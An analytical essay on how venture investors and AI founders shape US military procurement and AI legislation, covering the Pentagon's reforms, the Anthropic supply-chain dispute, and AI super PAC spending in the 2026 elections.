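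Musk and Sam Altman have an even longer record of conflict. They founded OpenAI with others in 2015, and Musk later left, started xAI and sued OpenAI. In January 2025 Trump presented Stargate, a data-centre project led by OpenAI and its partners, at the White House. Musk, then one of Trump's closest advisers, publicly said that the backers did not have the money, but the project went ahead. The next month Musk led a $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI, which its board rejected. Joe Lonsdale's firm, 8VC, joined the bid, while Thrive Capital, Founders Fund and Sequoia owned shares in OpenAI.

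These alliances have also shifted. In September 2026 Sacks portrayed alarm about AI as a political ploy by the leading developers. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had prompted new calls for reform, was "orchestrated". Axios reported that both Musk and Altman had backed a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a slowdown. This put Musk on the same side as Altman, whom he had fought in court, and against Sacks, his former colleague at PayPal.

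On this evidence, the investors and founders taken together do not meet Dahl's test for a ruling group, because they have no settled membership, they often want different things, and some of them lose. A smaller group might still meet it. The partners of Andreessen Horowitz, for example, are easy to identify and can make decisions through their firm, but showing that they regularly beat determined opponents would require a wider set of cases.

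### Interests, beliefs and coordination

Connected investors can produce a large effect without planning it. In March 2023 Founders Fund and other venture firms advised their startups to withdraw money from Silicon Valley Bank, where much of the industry kept its cash. Customers tried to take out $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. Each firm had a good reason to get its companies' money out first. Their connections spread the warning quickly, but the run needed no leader or common goal. It also threatened startups they all depended on.

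Many investors then wanted the government to protect the deposits, Sacks among the loudest, and the government guaranteed $175 billion. Regulators also feared runs on other banks, so they may have wanted the same outcome as the investors. The case therefore fails Dahl's second condition, and the guarantee is not clear evidence that the investors won as a united group.

Shared beliefs also exist, though they are patchier. After The New York Times published an investigation of Sacks's holdings in late 2025, dozens of his friends in the industry praised him on the social network X and attacked the newspaper. Their praise fits the mutual admiration that Mills described. It is not known whether anybody organised the posts, and people who like Sacks and distrust the press would have needed little prompting. The same people disagree about how dangerous AI is and who should decide its military uses,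 two of the most important subjects on which a political group would need a common position.

Deliberate coordination is easiest to prove on particular projects, where participants sign documents. Anduril's $5 billion funding round and Musk's bid for OpenAI were joint decisions, but the partners changed from one deal to the next. Investing in the same company also doesn't commit investors to each other's politics.

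These investors and founders can therefore fairly be called a "network", since they share many interests and some beliefs and coordinate on particular projects, but the word is misleading if it suggests a standing group that decides policy together. Their rivalries offer some protection on questions that divide them, such as whether the Pentagon should use Claude, but much less where nearly all of them would gain, for instance from weaker state AI laws or larger military orders for startups. Musk and Altman could support the same bill without settling their differences or even speaking, and any serious opposition to it would have to come from outside the industry.

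## Investor influence over what armed forces buy

Nearly all the investors and founders described above would gain if the armed forces bought more from startups. The Pentagon would have to buy differently to do so, because its usual procedures take longer than a young company can wait. Those procedures have changed a good deal since 2020, mostly in the direction investors wanted. It is less clear whether investors caused the change, because members of Congress and officials of both parties also wanted much of it.

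### One buyer and five big sellers

The Pentagon signs contracts worth more than $400 billion a year, and for most weapons it is the only American customer. It also has few sellers to choose from. *Private Finance and the Quest to Remake Modern Warfare*, a Quincy Institute paper by Michael Brenes and William Hartung, counts more than 50 major contractors in the 1980s and early 1990s but only five today: Lockheed Martin, RTX (formerly Raytheon), Boeing, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman. The Pentagon encouraged contractors to merge after the Cold War, hoping that lower overheads would reduce prices. The paper, published by a think tank that favours military restraint, finds no evidence of those savings. The five companies now share well over $100 billion a year in Pentagon contracts.

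A major weapon traditionally goes through three separate processes. Military staffs write a requirement, budget officials request the money about two years before anyone can spend it, and acquisition officials choose a supplier and manage the contract. If a startup demonstrates a better drone after the budget request has gone in, the officer who wants it may have no money to buy it until a later year. The F-35 fighter, an extreme case, took 23 years from conception to approval for full-rate production.

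The Defense Innovation Unit offers a quicker route. It publishes a problem, companies reply with a short pitch, and the unit tries to sign a prototype agreement within a few months. It uses contracts called "other transactions", which are exempt from most procurement regulations and so from some of the oversight that protects taxpayers. If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and the prototype works, the Pentagon can order production without holding a second competition. Congress first allowed these contracts for NASA in 1958 and extended them to military prototypes in the 1990s, long before the present venture boom.

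### From fund returns to buying rules

Schwarz argues that venture investors have remade this market to suit themselves. Her argument has five steps.

1. A venture fund depends on a few companies growing enormously within about ten years.
2. A weapons startup cannot grow like that if its main customer buys slowly. Ordinary Pentagon contracts took 18 to 24 months to finalise, while funding rounds are 12 to 18 months apart, so a startup might have to raise money again before it had any sales to show.
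3. Investors therefore try to change the customer, through lobbying, advice to officials and lawsuits.
4. They also promote a view of future war in which their products are indispensable.
5. The Pentagon adopts their language and timetable, and new buying rules follow.

The first two steps follow from the arithmetic of venture funds, and there is plenty of evidence for the third. More than 50 former Pentagon officials had joined venture firms by the time Schwarz wrote. Andreessen Horowitz spent $1 million on lobbying in 2023, though this was less than established contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which usually spends more than $10 million a year. Eric Schmidt's national commission on AI urged "more agile acquisition" in its 2021 report, while he held stakes in military ventures.

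The view of war in the fourth step is that bureaucracy is the main obstacle to military strength, the primes build the wrong weapons, and cheap autonomous machines will win the next war, which may come soon, probably with China. Schmidt's commission mentioned China 604 times. Schwarz points out that investors do not need the war to happen. If the danger is plausible enough to raise a startup's valuation, they can sell their shares before anyone finds out whether the prediction was right.

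As evidence for the last step, she cites Pentagon programmes that resemble Silicon Valley's products or copy its phrases. The Army ran an experiment called the "10X Platoon". Officials explained a plan to link the sensors of all the armed services by comparing it to Uber. Replicator, a drone programme announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, roughly the pace a venture fund would choose. The Pentagon also created separate buying procedures for software in 2020 and made more use of flexible contracts, from which Anduril and Palantir have benefited.

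Schwarz works from public statements, press reports and other scholars' writing, and her article has no section on method. These sources show what investors wanted and how they argued for it, but not what the Pentagon would have bought if investors had kept quiet. Similar language is weak evidence of influence, because an army can pick up a fashionable phrase without buying anything from the people who coined it. In the case of Replicator, the first weapon the Pentagon publicly named was the Switchblade 600, made by AeroVironment, a listed company that had been selling drones to the military for decades. Anduril's drones came later. Schwarz also does not look for changes that investors wanted and failed to get, so her examples cannot show how often they succeed.

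The lawsuits are better evidence of influence. In 2014 SpaceX sued the Air Force for awarding launch contracts without competition, and dropped the case when the Air Force opened launches to other bidders. In 2016 Palantir sued the Army because its plan for a new intelligence system excluded Palantir's existing product. Palantir won in court and later won a contract for the system, which Schwarz puts at $823 million. The Army would have gone ahead with its original plan if nobody had sued, so Palantir did influence the purchase in the strict sense. But it did so by getting a court to enforce a 1994 law that already required agencies to consider commercial products.

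Schwarz accepts that military buying may need an overhaul. She objects that a startup can release a faulty product and fix it later, but a faulty weapon may kill civilians before it is fixed. She also fears that an industry whose investors need rapid growth will come to welcome war, or at least the expectation of it.

### Promises that outrun the weapons

Brenes and Hartung are more worried about weapons that do not work. They describe many technologies that were supposed to transform war. In Vietnam, American forces used electronic sensors to find enemy fighters in the jungle, and the other side responded with decoys such as fake bridges. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb was enough to destroy a target. Government auditors later found that aircraft had dropped an average of 11 tons of guided bombs and 44 tons of unguided bombs for each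 target they destroyed.

All of these examples come from the traditional system of government programmes and established contractors, so they are weaker evidence against venture capital than they first appear. They show that the Pentagon has often expected too much of new technology. Venture investors did not create this problem, but they could make it worse because they profit from optimism.

The Quincy Institute brief has more direct evidence from Ukraine, where combat tests drones harder than a demonstration to investors does. It cites a Wall Street Journal investigation, which found that most small drones from American startups had performed badly there and that Ukrainians considered them expensive, glitchy and hard to repair. Many turned to Chinese models. The brief dates from 2024, and some of the American drones have probably improved since.

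Rebellion Defense, a software company that Schmidt backed, raised $150 million and was valued at $1 billion within two years of its founding, far more than its sales supported. It hired lobbyists and former Pentagon staff but never got the large contract on which its plans depended, and its chief executive resigned in 2023. Its investors bore the losses. Brenes and Hartung warn that investors might not bear them if the armed forces already relied on the company, because the government would be tempted to rescue it.

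One further concern is that retired officers who join a venture firm do not count as lobbyists, so they escape restrictions that would apply if they lobbied their former offices for a weapons maker. Another is that private funds do not have to disclose their investors, some of which may be foreign governments. In 2024 Saudi Arabia was considering a partnership with Andreessen Horowitz as part of a planned $40 billion investment in AI. That would not give Saudi officials control of an American drone company, because limited partners do not run a fund, but Congress and the public could not easily check what the officials had been promised.

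### Who wanted the reforms of 2025 and 2026

In June 2023, 13 investors and technology companies, including Founders Fund, Lux Capital, General Catalyst, Palantir and Anduril, wrote to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. They asked him to modernise the department, bring private capital closer to military needs, give technology companies better reasons to sell to the Pentagon, and create a "bridge fund" for products that worked but had no budget line. Congress had already started a small fund of this kind in 2022. The letter records what investors wanted before the Trump administration took office.

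The third request came closest to being met in April 2025, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to prefer commercial products and flexible contracts. Hegseth had issued a similar instruction for software a month earlier. Startups gain from both, because they usually sell finished products and few have the accounting staff that traditional contracts require. But the Pentagon had held nearly all the necessary powers for years, and in 2024 Kathleen Hicks, deputy defence secretary under President Biden, had also called for fundamental reform of military buying. The order made an existing option the normal choice, and the investors' campaign may have helped persuade officials to use it.

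In another reform, in November 2025, Hegseth put groups of related programmes under "portfolio acquisition executives", who are supposed to move effort and funds from failing programmes to ones that work. Congress wrote the new posts into the annual defence act that December. Investors like this arrangement because a promising drone no longer has to wait for its own programme. But the idea came from an expert panel that Congress had set up to study military buying, which recommended portfolio executives in January 2019, when Anduril was less than two years old. Congress also kept much of its control, since it still assigns most money to particular programmes.

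The same defence act shows why it is difficult to credit one group with a result. Both chambers had passed versions that would have made it easier for the armed forces to repair their own equipment, which requires technical data from the manufacturers. Negotiators removed these provisions from the final text after trade associations for the established contractors objected. Employees of Palantir and another technology company had argued in 2024 that the Pentagon should demand fewer intellectual property rights. The outcome therefore suited them too, but the established contractors wanted it at least as much and had more lobbyists.

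A reform of January 2026 went against at least one venture-backed supplier. Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause in every contract for AI services that allows the Pentagon to use the services for any lawful purpose. The clause was not among the requests in the 2023 letter. It limits which uses an AI company can refuse, whoever its investors are, and it led to the dispute with Anthropic described below.

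Investors therefore probably hastened the first two reforms and helped decide which complaints about the Pentagon became familiar in Washington. The record does not show that they could have pushed either reform through against determined opposition. By 2025, some senior Pentagon officials had also been investors themselves. Emil Michael, who ran research and engineering, had invested in startups, and Stephen Feinberg, the deputy secretary, had co-founded the private equity firm Cerberus. They may have favoured faster buying without being lobbied.

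### Public money behind private funds

The Pentagon also helps to finance the investors. Its Office of Strategic Capital, set up in 2022, supports lending to companies in fields that matter to the armed forces. It also runs a programme with the Small Business Administration in which the government guarantees loans to approved investment funds, agreeing to repay the lenders if a fund cannot. The government does not own a share of the funds' profits.

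Suppose that a fund raises $100 million from private investors and borrows another $100 million for ten years at 5 per cent, with all the interest due at the end. It will owe $163 million. If its $200 million of investments triple to $600 million, the private investors keep $437 million, or 4.4 times their money, compared with three times if the fund had not borrowed. If the investments are worth only $150 million after ten years, the private investors lose everything and the government covers a shortfall of $13 million. (I leave out fees, which would lower the investors' return.) 

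The guarantee therefore encourages funds to take larger risks. That may be its purpose, since private lenders avoid weapons and hardware companies that need ten years to mature.

Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in 2023 that people with financial interests in the sector were helping to run the Office of Strategic Capital. The guarantee returns part of the risk to taxpayers, which weakens one argument for venture-backed weapons, that private investors bear the losses.

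Established contractors have started to work with venture firms as well as compete with them. In 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy that earns nearly all its revenue from the US government, formed a partnership with Andreessen Horowitz to bring the venture firm's companies to federal customers. The arrangement could save a startup years, because Booz Allen has security-cleared staff, existing contracts and long experience of particular agencies, which most startups lack. It could also create a conflict of interest if Booz Allen advised an agency on its needs and then helped one of Andreessen Horowitz's companies to meet them. Federal rules require contracting officers to look for such conflicts. Showing that the partnership had influenced a purchase would require a case in which an agency changed its choice because of it.

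### What the contracts are worth

Announcements of military contracts usually give a ceiling, the most that the government may spend. The government has to pay only for what it orders, which can be far less. The table compares some of the largest awards to venture-backed companies with what is known about those companies' sales.

| Company | Award | Announced value | Actual sales, for comparison |
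|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Army agreement, 2026 | Up to $20 billion over as long as ten years | $2.2 billion from all customers in 2025 |
| Palantir | Army agreement, 2025 | Up to $10 billion over ten years | About $1.9 billion from all US government customers in 2025 |
| SpaceX | Space Force launches, 2025 | An expected $5.9 billion for 28 launches | The Space Force orders launches year by year |

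Each of the two Army agreements mostly brings existing and future purchases under one set of terms. Palantir's agreement replaced 75 contracts. If the Army spent the full amount of each agreement evenly over ten years, it would pay Anduril $2 billion a year and Palantir $1 billion. Together, these payments would be less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's contract spending.

Venture-backed companies receive about 1 per cent of Pentagon contract spending, according to a commonly cited estimate. Company accounts suggest this is roughly right. Even if all of Anduril's revenue and all of Palantir's US government revenue in 2025 had come from the Pentagon, the total would have been $4.1 billion, or about 1 per cent of $400 billion. The figure would be higher with SpaceX included and lower without companies that have since listed on the stock market.

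Even the lower of the two estimates given earlier for investment in the sector in 2025, $17.9 billion, is more than four times that $4.1 billion. Investors are putting in this money because they expect the Pentagon to place orders later, so they have a strong reason to keep pressing for changes in how it buys. The small share also limits what anyone can claim about their success so far, since they have changed the rules more than where the money goes.

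### The case for the newcomers

Supporters of venture-backed weapons companies can point to space launch. Before SpaceX entered the market, the Air Force depended on United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, for its most important satellites. In the 2025 awards, SpaceX's 28 launches came to about $210 million each and United Launch Alliance's 19 to about $280 million each. The missions differ, so the prices are not exactly comparable, but a buyer is in a stronger position with two suppliers than with one. However, SpaceX got more than half of the launches, so the government could eventually come to depend on a new dominant supplier.

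Newcomers also pay for much of their own development. Under the cost-plus contracts common in large programmes, the government reimburses a company's costs and adds a fee, so taxpayers bear most of the loss if the weapon fails. Startups more often build the product first with their investors' money. Taxpayers did not have to cover Rebellion's failure, and Anduril's shareholders will bear the operating loss expected this year. Investors accept such losses because they hope for large profits later. Schwarz warns that a company which keeps the rights to its software could charge heavily once the armed forces cannot work without it. Taxpayers will keep saving money only if the Pentagon can still change supplier.

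The war in Ukraine is the strongest reason to doubt that investors invented the demand for new weapons. By 2024 Ukraine was making more than a million small drones a year, because its soldiers needed them and could not get enough artillery shells. Army officers around the world could see the results for themselves. Brenes and Hartung argue that missiles, artillery and armoured vehicles mattered more to Ukraine's defence, and that many of the drones were adaptations of existing technology. Drones have become more important since they wrote, which supports the investors' prediction. But Ukraine's success came from cheap machines that workshops could redesign within weeks, and American startups had trouble matching them. The war shows that armed forces need large numbers of cheap drones, but not necessarily the ones American investors have funded.

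### Who gave way in the Anthropic dispute

Schwarz fears that a software supplier could eventually hold the armed forces to ransom. In early 2026 the Pentagon accused Anthropic of attempting something similar, and the dispute that followed is the best available test of whether a rich AI company can impose conditions on the US military. The details below come mainly from Judge Rita Lin's ruling in the case, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

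Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for purposes including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could rely only on the contract to enforce these limits. It could not see how the military was using Claude, or switch off or alter a model it had already delivered.

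That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for how much AI could do with information about Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth held that no company should have a veto over military operations.

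On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep hostile saboteurs out of military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger and the second that it was essential.

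Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A formal designation followed, supported by a four-page memo from Emil Michael. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

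The Pentagon's contract gave it little leverage over Anthropic, because $100 million a year was less than 1 per cent of what the company earned in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The threat to Anthropic's business with other customers was much more serious. The company told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because many large businesses sell to the military and would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic.

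Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair hearing. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to order a boycott by contractors. By then the government's lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin granted a permanent injunction but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

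The Pentagon also had a serious argument. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. A commander could hardly depend on that during an operation. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond its terms of use. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer was writing on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump.

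Judges in Washington were more receptive to this argument. The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court, a federal appeals court, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, a company that openly sets limits on its product and enforces them honestly is not a supply-chain risk under the 2018 law.

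On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic argues that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not responded to the request by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed similar pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from purchases that fall under the 2018 law. Lin's ruling against the wider ban was still in effect when the appeals court announced its original decision.

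Investors had little visible effect on any of this. Omidyar Network, an investment firm, and Fifty Years, a venture firm, supported Anthropic in court, as did at least five technology trade associations, but the Pentagon did not change its position. Investors had, however, given Anthropic the money to build a business with many other customers, which allowed it to refuse the Pentagon's demand. Anduril, which sells mainly to armed forces, would find it much harder to refuse such a demand.

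The Pentagon's bargaining power came partly from competition among suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, none of which had raised such concerns. He could not say that so easily if one company's AI became much better than the rest, or too deeply embedded to remove. There were already signs of this in April, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it less than two months after the president ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

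## Investor influence over AI law

An AI company can turn down a Pentagon contract, as Anthropic did, but it has to obey the law. Investors in AI therefore have good reason to shape the law while legislators are writing it, and since 2024 some have spent heavily trying to. Much of that spending and many of their meetings with politicians are public, but neither proves that the investors changed a decision.

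In July 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had a three-hour dinner with Donald Trump at his golf club in New Jersey, and soon afterwards they announced their support for him. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), a hostile account, quotes them saying that they had "confirmed" his AI policy with him, including the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. Trump repealed the order on his first day back in office. The two investors had access, gave money and got the result they wanted, but Trump would probably have repealed the order anyway, since he had already promised to do so at a rally in December 2023.

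Donors prefer politicians who already agree with them, so donations and favourable votes often go together even when the money has no effect. In 2025 Sam Altman gave the legal maximum, a few thousand dollars, to several Republicans who had helped the AI industry, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. One was Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep a proposed ban on state AI laws. Tillis had just announced his retirement and had little use for campaign money, so the gift is unlikely to have bought his vote.

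In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter limits on political money, describes the administration's friendliness to AI companies as a "return" on their gifts to Trump and his inauguration. That may be partly right, but Trump had campaigned on light regulation before most of those gifts arrived.

### What research finds about money and policy

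Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page made the best-known attempt to measure whose wishes the US government follows, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They took 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and recorded whether the government adopted each one within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middling incomes and among people at the 90th percentile. They also counted how many powerful interest groups were for and against it. Their model was roughly

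adoption = *a* + *b*₁ × (middle-income support) + *b*₂ × (high-income support) + *b*₃ × (net support from interest groups)

Each *b* measures how much one group's wishes matter when the other groups' wishes stay the same. The estimates were 0.76 for high-income people, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for middle-income people, the last of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The government adopted about 18 per cent of proposals that a fifth of high-income people supported, and about 45 per cent of those that four-fifths supported.

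Critics replied that the two income groups mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Omar Bashir showed in 2015, using simulated data, that this method can make middle-income people look powerless when they are not. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) found that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The richer group got its way on 53 per cent of those and the middle group on 47 per cent. One weakness of this count is that it treats a proposal supported by 51 per cent of one group and 49 per cent of the other as a disagreement.

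The more important limitation in applying the result to venture investors is that the 90th percentile meant a household income of about $146,000. Gilens and Page measured the preferences of people such as doctors and managers, and could only suggest that billionaires have even more influence. They also didn't measure donations, so their result cannot show how richer people get the policies they want.

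*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed about 40 papers on contributions and votes in Congress. In three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no significant effect or appeared to push votes away from what donors wanted. The paper also points out that companies would give far more if donations reliably bought valuable laws. The AI industry's donations are also small relative to its resources. The $180 million that Campaign Legal Center counted in AI industry gifts before the 2026 elections is about 0.15 per cent of what OpenAI raised in a single funding round.

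However, counting votes may miss what donors gain. In a 2016 experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, an advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting. Senior officials were available three to four times as often when the office learned that the visitors were donors. In *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman found that contributions were associated with more committee work by members who already sympathised with the donor. A donor may therefore get a clause changed or a bill stopped in committee, neither of which appears in a count of votes.

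*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) tracked 98 policy issues in Washington and found that the side with more money did not reliably win, but the side defending existing policy usually did. On this evidence, AI investors should find it easier to stop Congress from regulating AI than to get Congress to override state AI laws, because overriding them requires a new federal law.

### What the Little Tech Agenda asks for

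In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) set out their firm's political programme. They call bad government policy the biggest threat to startups, which they name "Little Tech" to distinguish them from the established giants. They promise to support politicians who help Little Tech and oppose those who don't, regardless of their party or their views on other issues.

Their argument against regulation is mainly about competition. A startup begins with a weaker brand, fewer customers and less money than the companies it challenges. If it becomes dominant, it has a reason to lobby for rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow. They call this regulatory capture and say it leads to "government-enforced monopolies and cartels", then stagnation.

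AI laws can burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with a law cost every company $10 million a year, a startup with $50 million in revenue would spend a fifth of it on compliance. Anthropic, at its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, would spend about 0.015 per cent. Large companies can also afford lawyers to shape the law's details.

But legislators can avoid most of this harm by exempting small companies, as the main state laws on advanced AI do. California's and New York's laws apply mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the startups in a typical venture portfolio would not have to comply. A rule on frontier models might still raise the price of the models these startups rent or delay new releases.

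The firm's interests extend well beyond startups. Andreessen sits on Meta's board, as Techdirt points out, and his firm has invested in OpenAI. By the agenda's logic, a rule that burdens only the biggest developers would help Little Tech, yet the firm has opposed several such rules. It may sincerely believe that thresholds will fall over time or that regulators will expand their powers. It would also profit if its largest holdings faced fewer rules.

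### Who paid for the 2026 campaigns

Leading the Future, the largest AI political network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It operates through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not donate to candidates or coordinate with them as a donor would. Its launch statement, quoted by Gizmodo, called it "the political and policy center of gravity for the AI industry". Fortune (2025) reported that it would back candidates of both parties and follow David Sacks's position on regulation.

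Andreessen and Horowitz have each given the AI super PAC network $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) names Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity as other early backers. *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026) reports that the network had announced a total of more than $140 million by April 2026.

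Leading the Future's main demand is federal preemption, the displacement of state laws by federal law. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) summarises the industry's argument that 50 different sets of rules would slow developers and give China an advantage. Preemption could come with strict federal rules, but the group wants light ones.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Both networks have separate arms for Democrats and Republicans. Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a non-profit connected with it, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. Even with that condition, a gift for policy work may free other donors' money for campaigning.

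Campaign Legal Center's figure of more than $180 million covers gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to both sides. White explains in *Tech Influence Watch* that adding this figure to the super PACs' spending would count the same dollar twice, once when a donor gives it and again when a committee spends it. After the election, White's tracker, which uses federal filings, put AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Some of the difference was unspent, as Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million. More went to groups that do not report it as spending on a congressional race, such as Build American AI, a non-profit offshoot of Leading the Future that runs advertisements about issues.

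Even when a super PAC reports its spending, voters cannot always see where the money goes. Birnbaum (2026), in Bloomberg, describes a Campaign Legal Center complaint to the Federal Election Commission about Leading the Future's two party arms. The complaint alleges that the arms sent over 90 per cent of their spending through newly formed Delaware companies with no public presence, which hid the final recipients. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) puts the amount at more than $30 million.

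The network copied its methods from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz also funds, and the two share a spokesman. Fairshake spends very large sums to punish a few opponents and small amounts on many friendly candidates who are likely to win. It claimed victory in 86 of its 93 races in 2026, or 92 per cent. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A group that backed the same favourites and tossed a coin in the competitive races could expect to win nine of those 18, and 90 per cent overall. Fairshake's success rate is therefore almost no evidence that its spending changed the results.

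### How the investors fared

The table lists the main contests over AI law since 2025 and their results for Andreessen Horowitz and its allies.

| Contest | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on state AI laws, July 2025 | Congress to pass it | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | No separate state law | Became law |
| Presidential order, December 2025 | Federal action against state laws | Trump signed it |
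| New York's RAISE Act, December 2025 | No separate state law | Became law in a weaker form |
| New York congressional primary, June 2026 | Defeat of Alex Bores | Bores lost to another candidate who campaigned on AI safety |
| Congressional elections, November 2026 | A Congress that favours a light national rulebook | Democrats won control, and the biggest competitive bet lost |

The ban, usually called the moratorium, would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The House passed it by one vote as part of a budget bill. Andreessen Horowitz and several large technology companies supported it, while state attorneys general from both parties, many Republican governors and child-safety campaigners opposed it. The opposition was smaller than the 99 votes suggest, because senators who wanted a ban joined the majority once a compromise had collapsed. They included Ted Cruz,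 who had led the effort to pass the ban. Still, the investors could not get the law despite having rich allies and a friendly president. An attempt to put preemption into that year's defence act also failed.

Trump's order that December gave the investors part of what Congress had refused. As described above, OpenAI and Google had also lobbied for it, so the investors may not have been decisive. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department has to persuade a court that the law is invalid, and states can keep enforcing it in the meantime. Stan still listed a national rulebook among Leading the Future's aims in November 2026.

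The state laws are harder to classify as wins or losses for investors. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, after opposition from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Meta but also from senior Democrats such as Nancy Pelosi. A year later he signed SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act little more than a week after Trump's order, despite the threat of federal lawsuits. But she had negotiated changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm.

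Investors failed to prevent either law but may have helped to weaken both. The research on access suggests that lobbying matters most for this kind of change. However, Newsom and Hochul had their own reasons to avoid driving AI companies away, and Hochul wanted New York's rules to resemble California's. Proving that investors influenced the changes would require drafts and correspondence from the governors' offices.

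Bores, a state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, then ran for Congress in Manhattan, and Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him as a warning to others. Its advertisements attacked him for having worked at Palantir, which had contracts with immigration enforcement, although Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of the group's backers. Public First spent about $15 million in his favour. Sledge's total for both sides is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, but that is still more than a quarter of what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the election cycle.

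Bores came second to Micah Lasher, even though Bores's side spent nearly twice as much. Lasher had other advantages, including the endorsement of the retiring congressman, Jerrold Nadler, for whom he had once worked. Leading the Future can claim the defeat of an opponent, but it gained little in policy because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny, Bores told The Intercept that the spending had made AI a more prominent issue.

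After that, the network became more careful. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The largest amount spent on such a race supported Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Stan puts this spending at $4.8 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, at nearly $4.1 million. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called Graham "Data Center Darline", won the race.

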